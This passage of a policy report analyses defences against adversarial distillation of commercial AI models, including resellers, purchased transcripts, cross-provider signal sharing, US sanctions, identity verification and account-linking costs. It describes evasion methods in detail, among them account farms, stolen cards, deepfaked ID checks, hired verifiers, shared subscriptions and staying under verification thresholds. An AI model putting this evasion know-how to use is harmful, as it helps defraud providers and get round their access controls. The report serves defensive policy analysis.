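CNAS also treats resellers as a route for Chinese intelligence gathering. A congressional investigation found that major resellers send traffic over the networks of China Telecom and China Unicom, and Chinese law requires such telecom companies to cooperate with the security services. However, connections to AI services are normally encrypted, so a telecom company could see where the traffic goes but could not easily read it. A reseller that handles customers' prompts in readable form is a greater risk to their privacy.

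Much of this business is probably already criminal. CNAS mentions wire fraud, money laundering and unauthorised access to computers under American law. But the people responsible are hard to reach. In December 2024 Microsoft sued the operators of a service that resold stolen access to OpenAI models on Azure, which customers used to make fake images of people without their consent. The defendants it named were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom. Even after losing in court, an operator can often start again under another company name.

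### Buying other people's conversations

A distiller can also avoid the provider and buy existing conversations. Some come from resellers, whose customers usually don't know their conversations are saved. Others come from people with legitimate accounts, and Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) describes this trade as the hardest part of distillation to stop.

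If a programmer in Ohio uses Claude for a month and then sells the transcripts, Anthropic sees a real customer with a real payment card, working normal hours on a normal variety of tasks. These four signals are accurate, and none of them suggests distillation. The sale happens elsewhere, perhaps months later. The seller may have broken the terms of use, but Anthropic would have to learn about the sale before it could enforce them.

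Relay accounts could supply enough exchanges to matter for distillation. If 40 accounts like the one Anthropic investigated each handled 20,000 exchanges, they would yield 800,000, the same as the number of examples in the fine-tuning set for DeepSeek's R1. The distiller would have to discard some, but would also learn which tasks paying customers care about.

A distiller that buys transcripts can't choose the questions, so it may find few examples of a rare skill. It also can't have the teacher grade its student's latest attempts. The transcripts contain only what the original customer could see, so they normally lack the hidden reasoning. Restrictions on what the API returns therefore still work against bought transcripts, as does a watermark, but account bans have no effect on conversations already saved.

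Providers could warn customers that cheap access through a reseller may compromise their privacy. A company whose employees use a reseller may be giving its unpublished code to a competitor. The warning would not deter customers who deliberately sell transcripts.

### Sharing signals between companies

Companies can recover some of the missing information by comparing their findings. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had started to share information about adversarial distillation by April 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. In June, the Frontier Model Forum's executive director told Congress that all six of its members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had joined a voluntary agreement to share information about threats and vulnerabilities (Meserole, 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*).

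The agreement therefore covers the three large American cloud companies as well as most of the leading developers. In June it did not cover any aggregator or xAI, although US agencies say distillers have also targeted xAI's Grok. CNAS wants the Forum to admit both xAI and aggregators. It thinks aggregators would cooperate because they would have no business without access to American models. Neither CNAS nor Meserole reports how many campaigns the sharing has exposed, so its effect is still hard to judge.

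A fraud case from April 2026 shows how one company can add to another's evidence. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps and used Claude to play thousands of fictional users. It used a different company's model to suggest replies to its paid human workers, and another model to make profile pictures. No single exchange revealed the scheme, because the instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-playing app. Anthropic pieced the scheme together and gave the other providers the details relevant to them. In a distillation campaign, one provider might likewise see only the task writing and another only the grading.

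Sharing prompts would expose the private messages of customers wrongly suspected, so CNAS proposes sharing hashes instead. A hash function turns text of any length into a short string of characters. The same text always produces the same string, but the string doesn't contain the text. If OpenAI and Google each upload the hashes of suspicious prompts to a common database, a match shows that both received the same prompt. Members of the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism use this method to find copies of terrorist material without sending one another the files.

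Hash matching works better for identical files than for prompts. With an ordinary hash function, changing one letter produces a completely different string, so prompts that insert different topics into the same template would never match. Providers could hash the fixed part of the template separately. They could also use a function that gives similar strings for similar texts, and CNAS refers to "similar or matching" hashes, but such strings reveal more about what the customer wrote. Even ordinary hashes protect short prompts poorly, because anyone with the database can hash likely guesses and look for a match.

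Hashes would also do little to detect relayed or purchased conversations, which rarely repeat. And a match may be innocent, since a popular coding tool sends the same instructions to several providers for all its users. Sharing details of payment cards, servers and account pools is probably more useful. Alibaba's accounts, for example, also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so a provider that discovered such a pool could help others find several campaigns.

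Such details would also help detection more than combining all the providers' traffic. In the earlier example with five providers, attack prompts make up 2 per cent of the traffic at each, so they still make up 2 per cent of the combined traffic. But if the providers can agree on which accounts probably belong to one operator, they can examine those accounts' prompts as a group, where attack prompts may make up most of the window.

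Sharing alerts between providers can also harm honest customers. A data-labelling firm wrongly banned from Claude can normally switch to GPT or Gemini. If every provider automatically banned accounts on a shared list, the same mistake could put the firm out of business. Each provider should therefore treat another's alert as a reason to investigate and decide for itself whether to close the account. The provider that issued the alert should withdraw it if the customer's appeal succeeds.

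### Legal limits on sharing

American antitrust law makes companies cautious about cooperating because it restricts agreements between competitors, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete for the same customers. If they jointly decided whom to refuse, a rejected customer could accuse them of an illegal boycott. In 2014 the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission stated that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information should not raise antitrust concerns, because the information is technical and doesn't include prices. In 2015 Congress exempted the sharing of cyber threat indicators from antitrust law.

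CNAS explains that signals of distillation do not fit these rules well, because a distiller misuses a commercial service and need not break into a network or install malicious software. A stolen API key is probably similar enough to an ordinary cyber threat to fit them, but a repetitive prompt from a paying customer is much less similar.

The other law, the Stored Communications Act, limits when a provider may disclose its customers' messages and records. It allows disclosure to protect "the rights or property of the provider". This exception could cover disclosures OpenAI makes to protect its own models, but it is less clear whether OpenAI may disclose a customer's records to help Google protect Gemini.

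CNAS wants the two agencies to state that companies may share account details, network origins, patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts, all of which it calls "noncontent" signals. That label is debatable for hashed prompts, since their purpose is to show what a customer wrote. Official guidance would reassure companies but could not change the law, and a court might disagree with it. Meserole also asks for clarity about export-control law and about whether information that companies volunteer to the government could later become public.

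These doubts have slowed sharing without preventing it, since the companies began before receiving any of the guidance CNAS and Meserole requested.

### What government agencies can add

Companies can often tell that several accounts belong together without knowing who controls them. CNAS thinks the NSA could tell them, including which companies are behind resellers' servers and whether there are links to the Chinese state. The NSA already shares unclassified intelligence with arms manufacturers through its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center. CNAS recommends doing the same for AI companies, because few have staff or offices cleared to handle classified information. It also recommends security clearances for a small number of investigators.

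The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI recommends comparing activity across model providers, cloud platforms and aggregators, and calls for sharing information with allied countries. Because the advisory is public, it has to leave out anything that would help distillers avoid detection. Private briefings could be more specific, but companies would then be banning customers on evidence that those customers could not see or challenge.

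Smaller developers need simpler help, because they may lack a team to use such intelligence. CNAS suggests that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation publish advice on checking business customers, limiting usage and spotting unusual traffic. In October 2026, members of both parties introduced a bill that would have the center's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, develop guidance on distillation, according to *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026).

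### US measures against distillers and intermediaries

The White House's main policy document is NSTM-4, a memorandum Michael Kratsios issued on 23 April 2026. It commits the administration to sharing information with companies, developing good practice and exploring ways to hold foreign distillers accountable. It also accepts that distillation has legitimate uses. *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), criticises NSTM-4 for naming no specific penalties and for ignoring the role of advanced chips, which distillers need to train on what they have collected.

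Congress has considered a more detailed measure. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would require the Commerce Department to identify foreign companies that extract capabilities from American models, as well as those that run networks of fraudulent accounts for them. A government committee would then vote on adding them to the Entity List, and the president could freeze their assets in the United States. (CNAS describes the State Department as keeping the bill's public list of offenders, but an amendment on 22 April gave that job to Commerce.)

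The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April by 43 votes to none. It had not become law by 15 November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) still urged the government to pass it. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027. IAPS supports the bill but notes that it doesn't address the antitrust and privacy questions. IAPS also considers annual assessments too slow, and a three-year period too short, for a field in which new models appear every few months.

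American companies already need a licence to export controlled goods or technology to anyone on the Entity List, and the government usually refuses to grant one. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the list, but that the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing. By mid-October, the administration had still listed no company for distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

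In late November, the Commerce Department added seven South-East Asian companies to its blacklist because of the risk that they would pass advanced processors to unauthorised users, according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* and Global Times' *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary*. One of the companies belongs to Alibaba, which denies diverting chips. The listing puts pressure on Alibaba, which Anthropic accuses of distillation, but it does not punish distillation or affect resellers.

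Listing a reseller might achieve little anyway. As of June, the Commerce Department did not treat an AI model's answers as subject to export controls, so an American provider could perhaps keep serving a listed company legally. CNAS therefore recommends an emergency order under the president's economic powers. The order would first impose financial sanctions on resellers and forbid American companies to provide AI services to the Chinese developers, then freeze the developers' assets if they continued. CNAS also supports the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give Commerce explicit authority over remote access.

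A rule that took effect on 19 November restricts some remote access to computing power, covering overseas data centres that supply large amounts of it to Chinese companies. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that action against distillation would affect Chinese developers sooner than limits on computing power, because they use distilled data to improve existing models. He expects the computing limits to matter more for the large training runs behind new flagship models.

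### Objections to the measures

*How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) sets out the objections that the government could not enforce a general ban on distillation and that a ban would protect two or three leading laboratories. The alternative is to punish the fraud. A prosecutor who can show that a reseller used stolen cards does not have to prove what a student model learned or settle who owns a model's answers. This approach also leaves alone researchers and small companies that distil models openly. It fits the evidence about resellers well, but it would not apply to a distiller that buys transcripts from willing customers who used their own names and cards.

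Sanctions on intermediaries could also hurt lawful businesses. CNAS proposes listing foreign aggregators that do too little to check their customers and have carried a distiller's traffic, even unknowingly. A small aggregator could lose access to American technology because one of its thousands of customers was dishonest. It would be fairer to warn aggregators first, give them a deadline to improve their checks, and list only those that refuse.

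China has threatened unspecified "countermeasures" if the United States uses the accusations to hold back Chinese AI companies, according to Tom's Hardware. The US administration's hesitation in June suggests it takes the risk of wider damage to relations with China seriously. Action against resellers in Hong Kong and Singapore may be easier to agree on than sanctions against Alibaba, particularly where local authorities already prosecute card fraud.

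## Verifying who holds an account

A reseller can open accounts with stolen cards and false names because the provider usually knows little about the person signing up. Verified access is meant to prove that a customer is a real person or company, find accounts that the same party runs, and keep banned parties out. A tool that does one of these well may not help with the others. For example, a passport check proves that a customer is a real person, but 500 employees of one distiller could all pass it.

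### Proving that a customer is real

The usual check on a person compares their identity document with a live picture of their face. Anthropic asks customers for a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and sometimes for a selfie taken with a phone or webcam, according to its *Identity verification on Claude*. A contractor, Persona Identities, runs the check, which typically takes under five minutes.

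Software of this kind looks for signs of tampering in the document and checks that the camera is pointing at a live person rather than a photograph. It then converts the face in the document and the face on camera into lists of numbers, and accepts the customer if the lists are similar enough. Requiring a closer match keeps out more impostors but also rejects more genuine customers whose photographs are old or badly lit. Qian (2026) writes in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* that AI services can now produce fake documents that pass verification on major platforms and that criminals use deepfakes to get through the face check, but she gives no success rates.

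To verify a company, the provider starts with official records. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* requires the company's legal name and address and, on request, a registration or tax number and proof that the applicant is authorised to act for the company. OpenAI may compare these details with business registers and tax records.

A provider can learn little about who controls a company from a genuine entry in a register. Anthropic found that MiniMax had set up its own reseller through a shell company with no obvious links to MiniMax. The reseller offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. To expose such an arrangement, a provider has to trace the shares to the people who ultimately hold them, called beneficial owners. The check fails if the named owner is a stand-in, and it can delay an honest start-up with investors in several countries.

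Company ownership has also become harder to trace in the United States. Puplett (2026) reports in *The US KYC landscape just shifted. Here's what banks need to understand* that the Treasury's financial-crimes office has permanently ended ownership reporting for American companies and will delete the data they filed. Banks still have to ask their own customers who owns them, but an AI company can't normally see the answers, so it depends largely on what the customer chooses to disclose.

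### Linking accounts

Every login gives the provider an internet address and a device fingerprint, which is made up of details of the browser, screen and operating system. Two accounts with the same address or fingerprint may belong to the same party. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes an AI video company that received more than 105,000 attempts to sign up for free trials in a month from 251 internet addresses, an average of about 420 per address. Kirk works for Okta, which sells login software, but a provider could notice that pattern without a specialist product.

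More careful operators are harder to link. Alibaba's first pool of accounts used connections that appeared to come from private homes, and some criminals use browsers that disguise the device. Even careful operators make mistakes, though. The reseller account that relayed the virus grant application had a randomly generated email address and an American connection, but Anthropic traced its operator's logins to proxies shared with a banned account farm.

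Shared details can also implicate innocent people. Didit's *The Access-Layer Playbook Against Model Extraction*, a sales guide from an identity-checking company, acknowledges that colleagues share internet addresses, families share devices, and some developers have good reason to hold two accounts. A shared payment card is usually stronger evidence, though a web agency may use one card to pay for several clients' accounts.

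A provider that has collected selfies can also search them. An ordinary face check compares the customer with one document, whereas a one-to-many search compares the customer with every face on file. It could show that one person holds 40 accounts under different names. But the risk of error grows with the size of the file. If f is the chance that the software wrongly matches two strangers, and N is the number of faces on file, the chance of at least one wrong match is

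1 − (1 − f)ᴺ

If f is one in a million, a search against 2,500 faces on file has a 0.25 per cent chance of producing a wrong match, and a search against a million faces has a 63 per cent chance. A provider with millions of verified customers would need far more accurate software, or people to examine each match. Didit sells this kind of search but gives no error rate for it in the guide.

Didit argues that an operator with 20,000 accounts cannot supply a different face for each one, but this only helps if the provider has checked the account holders' faces. In the guide's example, a platform with 100,000 developers carries out the full identity check on only 2,500 of them, so a distiller that keeps its accounts below the threshold for that check never appears in the face search. Didit's other guide, *The Hydra Account Problem*, more soundly emphasises shared payment methods and timing, which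 helped to expose the February campaigns.

### Keeping a banned customer out

After confirming abuse, a provider can put the account's identifiers on a blocklist and check new accounts against it. Didit's blocklist automatically records the face, document, phone number, email address, internet address and device from the banned customer's session. The guide advises providers to find all the linked accounts before banning any, because a single ban warns the operator. Anthropic similarly tries to attribute suspicious accounts to an organisation before it acts.

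A determined operator can still return after a ban. In May 2026 Anthropic banned a platform that gave virologists in unsupported countries covert access to Claude. The operator was back within days, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions registered to new identities. Most identifiers on a blocklist are easy to replace. A face is harder to replace, but the operator can hire somebody else to complete a face check.

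Blocklists also go out of date. Phone companies reassign old numbers, and internet addresses pass from one customer to another, so entries for either should expire fairly quickly. A worse error occurs when a fraudster has used somebody else's passport, because the provider, and any others that share the list, may later refuse the real owner. Victims of identity theft therefore need a way to clear their names.

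### What providers required in late 2026

OpenAI introduced its organisation check in April 2025. According to IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a 'first step,' say analysts*, customers needed a government-issued document from a supported country, and each document could verify one organisation every 90 days. One person could therefore verify about four organisations a year.

OpenAI's rules have since become stricter. Depending on the product, it may require a business check, an identity check or both. Each person can verify only one account or organisation, and OpenAI may block those who try to verify more. Customers who fail a check keep the access they already had. OpenAI also occasionally asks other users for identification and makes no exceptions, according to its *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*.

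Anthropic began with the accounts that fraudsters preferred, announcing stricter checks in February 2026 on educational accounts, security-research programmes and start-ups. Start-up accounts are attractive because they can come with free credits, up to $100,000 from Anthropic and up to $350,000 from Google, according to Kirk.

In April, Anthropic began asking some customers for an identity document and a selfie. A privacy policy that took effect on 8 July covers these checks on Free, Pro and Max accounts, according to Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID*. Anthropic may ask for verification when a customer tries to use certain features or during a routine check. It can also require verification when it sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail verification.

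The companies have different policies on Chinese-owned customers. Since 5 September 2025, Anthropic has refused to serve any business more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in unsupported regions such as China, wherever the business operates. Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) compares this policy with those of Google and OpenAI. Google allows customers in Singapore and Hong Kong to use its services under terms that forbid distillation. OpenAI restricts access in China and Hong Kong but serves some Chinese-owned companies in places where it can enforce its protections.

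The Atlantic Council cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google had supplied Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. Anthropic's stricter rule would exclude such subsidiaries if their parents own more than half. It denies distillers an easy legal route, but it also excludes subsidiaries with ordinary uses and may send some of them to resellers. A provider can monitor a customer more easily when it knows the customer's name. In June, OpenAI suspended API users affiliated with Alibaba over suspected distillation.

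Anthropic restricts its Mythos models much more tightly. By September it had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, neither of which the general public could use. This is encouraging evidence for checking customers individually before giving them access, although Anthropic can only count the attempts it notices. Individual checks would be much harder for a product with millions of users.

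### When to check

Checking everyone at sign-up gives a distiller the least opportunity to collect answers anonymously, but every new customer has to go through it. Didit advises against full identity checks at that stage because they put off too many people. Its guide instead proposes the following for a platform with 100,000 developers:

| Group | Accounts | Check | Price of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
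| Free | 85,000 | none | – | $0 |
| Paying | 12,000 | network and device | $0.03 | $360 |
| High quota or credits | 2,500 | document, face, network and device | $0.33 | $825 |
| Organisations and researchers | 500 | business | from $2.00 | $1,000 |
| Accounts with an alert | about 200 a month | face again | $0.10 | $20 |

The total is about $2,200 in the first month, compared with $33,000 for a full identity check on everyone. Both figures are based on a vendor's prices and an invented set of customers. They leave out the cost of staff to handle appeals and the revenue lost when customers give up.

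The plan also leaves free accounts unchecked. Qian reports that resellers register API accounts in bulk to collect Anthropic's $5 in free credit. A provider that gives new customers anything of value should at least check their devices and networks at sign-up. These checks would cost another $2,550 at Didit's price and require no effort from the customer.

Checking customers when they request a higher quota concentrates the effort on heavy users. Alibaba's accounts, at more than 850 exchanges a day, would probably have needed a higher quota. But a quota check, like a rate limit, would miss lightly used accounts such as Moonshot's. Distillers can therefore avoid the check by using more accounts, though they then have to obtain them.

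Checking identity after an alert affects the fewest honest customers and gives them a chance to keep their accounts. But by then the distiller already has some of the answers and may abandon the account. Passing the check also doesn't prove innocence, because someone with a genuine passport can still be collecting training data.

### What an account adds to the cost of an exchange

Suppose an account that can pass the provider's checks costs a distiller c and yields q exchanges before the provider removes it. The account then adds c/q to the cost of each exchange, on top of any usage fees. The provider can raise this figure by making accounts more expensive or removing them sooner.

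The best published price data are for the weakest check, a code sent by text message. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* tracked sellers who pass this check for customers. In the year to July 2025, the average price was $0.10 in Britain, $0.26 in the United States, $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan. The researchers attribute the higher prices in Australia and Japan to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo identification. Such rules can evidently make fake accounts much more expensive, but $5 is still cheap, and a distiller can use numbers from another country unless the provider rejects them.

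Prices for getting past stronger checks are harder to find. Qian cites a black market in iris scans for Worldcoin, where a scan from Cambodia or Kenya cost less than $30. Worldcoin is a cryptocurrency project that used the scans to tell people apart. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* found a seller offering Google advertising accounts for £5 to €300 and promoting them as more trusted than ordinary ones. A Chinese site sold TikTok accounts that had apparently passed a real-name check. None of these is the price of a verified Claude or GPT account, so the figures of $30 and $300 below are rough guesses.

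Anthropic's counts give four values of q. Moonshot averaged about 56 exchanges per account in its ten-day episode, and Xiaomi about 267 in 20 days. The average in the February disclosure was about 667. Zhipu put 770,609 exchanges through its cleaning software while rotating through 273 accounts, or about 2,823 per account if it used no others.

| Cost of an account | Moonshot (56) | Xiaomi (267) | February (667) | Zhipu (2,823) |
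|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.26 (American phone check) | 0.5 cents | 0.1 cents | 0.04 cents | 0.01 cents |
| $4.93 (Japanese phone check) | 8.8 cents | 1.8 cents | 0.7 cents | 0.2 cents |
| $30 (a low guess for a real identity) | 54 cents | 11 cents | 4.5 cents | 1.1 cents |
| $300 (a high guess) | $5.36 | $1.12 | 45 cents | 11 cents |

To collect 800,000 exchanges at the February average, a distiller would need about 1,200 accounts. These would cost about $310 with American phone checks, $36,000 with $30 identities and $360,000 with $300 identities. A large AI developer could afford even $360,000, but a small one might not be able to. At Moonshot's rate, accounts with $300 identities would cost $4.3 million.

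These values of q are averages over the periods Anthropic observed. Some accounts may have been active before or after those periods, in which case the true cost per exchange would be lower.

How quickly a provider bans an account matters as much as the price of the identity used to open it. At its peak, Alibaba got about 857 exchanges a day from each account. If an account lasts 30 days at that rate, a $300 identity adds just over 1 cent to the cost of each exchange. If the provider bans the account within two hours, as Anthropic sometimes does, it yields about 71 exchanges and the identity adds $4.20 to each.

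Linking accounts also lowers q. Suppose each exchange has a one in 10,000 chance of getting its account banned, so an unlinked account lasts 10,000 exchanges on average. If a distiller runs 30 accounts and the provider can link them all, the provider can ban all 30 at the first detection, which comes after about 10,000 exchanges in total, or 333 per account. If each identity costs $30, linking raises the added cost per exchange from 0.3 cents to 9 cents.

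Free credits reduce the cost. If an account comes with credits worth b, the net addition is (c − b)/q, which can be negative. Anthropic's $5 credit would pay for 19 American phone checks. Kirk describes a service, Poison Claude, that collects $100 bonus credits from Amazon Web Services and had nearly 900 active users. Each of those credits is worth more than three $30 identities. Credits of $100,000 would justify setting up even an elaborate fake start-up. A provider can therefore deter fraud by releasing credits only after a thorough business check, without inconveniencing customers who pay for their own usage.

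Distillers can also spread the cost of an identity by using it at several providers. OpenAI's rule prevents one person from verifying two OpenAI accounts, but the same person can still verify at Anthropic and Google. The Cambridge researchers found that sellers use one SIM card on hundreds of platforms. But some purchases fail. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large seller's service worked only 21 per cent of the time, while another's worked more than 90 per cent.

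### Real people, shared subscriptions and stolen logins

People can get round an identity check by paying somebody else to take it. Qian reports that agents travel to poorer countries in Africa and Latin America to recruit people to do this. Her account rests on informal conversations and desk research, so it can't show how common the practice is. Didit concedes that real people with real documents and separate devices would defeat every identity control. Repeating the face check later would make the scheme harder to run, because the agent would have to keep each person available.

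A genuine subscription can also have many users. Resellers divide a $200 Claude Max plan among several customers and give each an hourly allowance of tokens. They profit because the plan's fixed price is far below the cost of the same usage through the API. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that teams at Chinese AI companies share subscriptions in much the same way. An identity check does not detect this sharing because the subscriber is real.

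The provider has to rely on traffic detection instead. Help Net Security reports that the agencies recommend stronger identity checks alongside it. A provider could also limit how many sessions a plan can run at once. Narrowing the price gap between subscriptions and API access would remove much of the incentive to share accounts, but honest heavy users would pay more.

Similarly, a provider that correctly verifies a reseller with genuine customers still learns nothing about the people whose requests the reseller passes on.

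A thief who uses a stolen login avoids the identity check. A session token is a piece of data that keeps a user logged in, so a thief who copies it can use the account without a password or a second security code. Kirk examined data that was stolen from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries and posted on Telegram in August 2026. The data included thousands of unexpired session tokens for technology and AI companies and dozens of valid API keys. One victim of this kind of theft received a $25,000 bill, and another organisation lost nearly $1 million.

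Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, made the same objection when OpenAI introduced its check, calling the check a "baby step" because criminals can take over a verified account. Kirk recommends that customers cap the spending on each API key and restrict the key to known internet addresses. Both measures limit what a thief can extract, so customers have good reason to adopt them whether or not the thief is a distiller.

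### Customer-identification law

The law requires banks to identify their customers, but AI companies mostly decide for themselves how much identification to ask for. A company that asks for more than its competitors may lose business to them, which is a good argument for a common rule.

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers, including the beneficial owners of businesses, and to make sure that their foreign resellers did the same. The records would include payment details, telephone numbers and the IP addresses customers connect from.

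The proposal covers computing services on which customers can run software of their choice. That would include a server that a reseller rents from an American company to relay requests. It might not include a service that only returns a model's answers, so a distiller could still use an ordinary model API without going through the new check. The proposal also concerns foreign customers, and a distiller with a false American identity would appear to be domestic.

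The Atlantic Council wants ownership disclosure to cover the whole chain of AI resellers and business customers. It also wants the government to track the officers and owners of restricted companies, so they can't return under a new name. It bases these proposals on the spyware trade, in which sellers moved across borders when one country tightened its rules. QuaDream, an Israeli company, set up a subsidiary abroad to reach European customers after Israel restricted its exports.

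The comparison fits companies like MiniMax's shell, but it has limits. Spyware companies sell to a few large customers, whereas an AI provider may have millions of small ones. A duty to establish who owns every business customer would burden small aggregators most, but a threshold based on volume would exempt most of them.

Qian raises the more basic objection that identity checks have encouraged a trade in other people's faces, much as phone checks led to farms of SIM cards. Someone who sells a face scan for a few dollars may later find that criminals have used it to open a bank account. The Cambridge prices show that stricter rules can make fake accounts more expensive, but a law that relies on face scans would also make each stolen scan more valuable.

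### Privacy, exclusion and lost customers

Identity checks create a new store of ID documents and selfies, which Persona holds for Anthropic. Anthropic can view them when it needs to, for instance to review an appeal, and promises not to train models on them. Its contract allows Persona to use the data to improve Persona's own fraud prevention. That is broader than Anthropic's assurance, on the same page, that it uses the data only to confirm who people are.

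Dagens' *You upload your ID. A machine runs 269 checks* draws on an anonymous investigation of Persona, which also works for OpenAI. It describes identity-checking systems that compare customers with sanctions lists, search for unfavourable news about them and calculate risk scores. Such screening is normal in banking, and the article does not show any wrongdoing. But customers who agree to prove their name may not expect to be screened this way. They also can't easily correct errors in their risk scores, because they never see them.

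Privacy also conflicts with account linking. A provider can't search for a face it has deleted, so a one-to-many search requires it to keep biometric data from honest customers. A provider could compromise by keeping face data only from accounts banned after human review. It could then recognise a banned person who returned, but it could no longer find one person behind several active accounts.

Some honest customers can't pass identity checks. OpenAI and Anthropic reject digital identity cards and mobile driving licences, even official ones, so a customer needs the physical document. OpenAI's limit of one account or organisation per person could also block a founder who leaves one company and starts another. People who use a pseudonym for their own safety, such as dissidents, have to trust the provider and its contractor with their real names.

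Others live in countries that the providers don't serve. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) reports that many of them turn to unofficial resellers, as do students and individual researchers who can't afford the official prices. They may not get the model they paid for. Qian describes an audit of 17 resellers in which a supposed Gemini 2.5 model scored 37 per cent on a medical test, compared with 84 per cent for the real one. Excluding these customers therefore damages some honest research and sends more business to the resellers that distillers depend on.

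Customers who pass verification may still be refused access. In *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, a customer complains that OpenAI refused them access even after Persona verified their documents in August 2025, so their project turned to competitors. One complaint can't show how often this happens, and neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's guide gives the number of genuine customers who fail verification or give up.

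When OpenAI rejects a customer, it doesn't explain the decision or let staff override it, though some customers can retry or appeal. Anthropic allows several attempts and then lets the customer contact its staff. This approach costs more to run, but a person can often recognise an honest customer with a damaged passport when the software can't.

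## Which layer acts at which step

An identity check can happen before a distiller sends its first prompt, while a watermark test is possible only once the student model exists. Most other defences act between these two points. Matching the three layers to the seven steps of a campaign shows where a distiller is exposed, but companies and researchers disagree about how to classify the defences and who should run them.

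### Rival classifications

Didit divides the defences into model controls, traffic detection and verified access. It assigns model controls to the model provider, traffic detection to the provider or an outside supplier, and verified access to "identity infrastructure", which Didit sells.

Libon and colleagues group the defences differently from Didit in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*. Their system level contains rate limits, monitoring for coordinated activity and legal enforcement of the terms of use. Their detection level contains watermarks, and a separate level contains output perturbation. They therefore use "detection" to mean finding a mark in text or in a finished model, whereas Didit uses it to mean watching live traffic.

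In February, Anthropic listed its own work under four headings: detection, intelligence sharing, access controls and countermeasures. The table shows where the main tools fit in the three schemes.

| Tool | Didit | Libon and colleagues | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden or altered reasoning | model controls | output perturbation | countermeasures |
| Monitoring of prompts and usage | traffic detection | system | detection |
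| Linking accounts | verified access | system | detection |
| Identity checks | verified access | not listed | access controls |
| Rate limits | not assigned | system | not listed |
| Watermarks | not listed | detection | not listed |
| Sharing signals between companies | not listed | not listed | intelligence sharing |

IAPS wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop a framework covering access controls, detection and monitoring, prevention and response, but it doesn't say which tools belong under each heading. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend detection, altered responses and information sharing as immediate actions. They mention identity checks only in their more detailed advice.

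Sources disagree most about which layer should handle account linking. Didit treats it as a job for identity software, while Anthropic counts its tools for finding coordinated accounts as part of its own detection work. Each view fits some of the evidence, since a face search needs identity records but shared prompt templates appear only in the provider's traffic.

Didit's list of owners also does not distinguish the company that supplies a tool from the one that decides what to do with the result. Persona compares selfies with passports for Anthropic, but Anthropic decides whom to check and whom to ban.

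Who runs each layer also depends on how users reach the model. A developer can run all three on its own API. On a cloud platform, the developer can still train the model not to write out its reasoning, but the cloud company holds the accounts and sees the traffic. Didit thinks account checks are often the only control an aggregator can realistically run. IAPS wants minimum standards mainly for smaller providers, cloud platforms and aggregators, because many lack the expertise to defend themselves and distillers can exploit the weakest.

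Anthropic has tried to close part of this gap by contract. According to *Anthropic запретила перепродажу и проксирование доступа к Claude* (2026), a usage policy due to take effect on 12 November bans customers from reselling subscriptions through proxies or misrepresenting their end users. The policy also applies to people who use Claude through cloud platforms, authorised resellers and other companies' products. But Anthropic may be unable to see when a cloud company's customer breaks these rules, so it still depends on the cloud company to enforce them.

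### The seven steps against the three layers

The table applies to a distiller who uses a commercial model through an API or a subscription. "No effect" means the layer can't directly hinder or reveal the step.

| Step | Model controls | Traffic detection | Verified access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Obtain accounts | No effect: sign-up doesn't involve the model | No effect: new accounts have sent no prompts | Raises the cost of false identities; can prevent entry if staff vet every customer |
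| 2. Spread the traffic | Raises the cost in experiments where shared random numbers make extra accounts less useful | Detects shared templates and timing | Detects shared cards, devices and networks |
| 3. Write the prompts | Raises the cost: the distiller has to find extraction prompts that the model doesn't reject | Detects repetitive prompts, but misses many taken from real users | No effect: a verified customer can still send extraction prompts |
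| 4. Collect the outputs | Prevents the collection of most hidden reasoning; can make the visible answers less useful | Detects unusual volume; rate limits raise the cost | Raises the cost if high quotas require an identity check |
| 5. Clean and check the data | No effect: the distiller does this on its own computers | No effect, unless the distiller has the teacher clean the data | No effect: the distiller needs no account |
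| 6. Train the student | No effect on the training process, though a watermark may later provide evidence | No effect, unless the teacher grades the student's attempts | No effect: the distiller needs no account |
| 7. Replace accounts and move to newer models | Raises the cost: some models ignore encrypted reasoning from a banned account | Detects familiar prompts in new accounts and sudden moves to a new model | Raises the cost: a blocklist stops new accounts that reuse a banned face, card or device |

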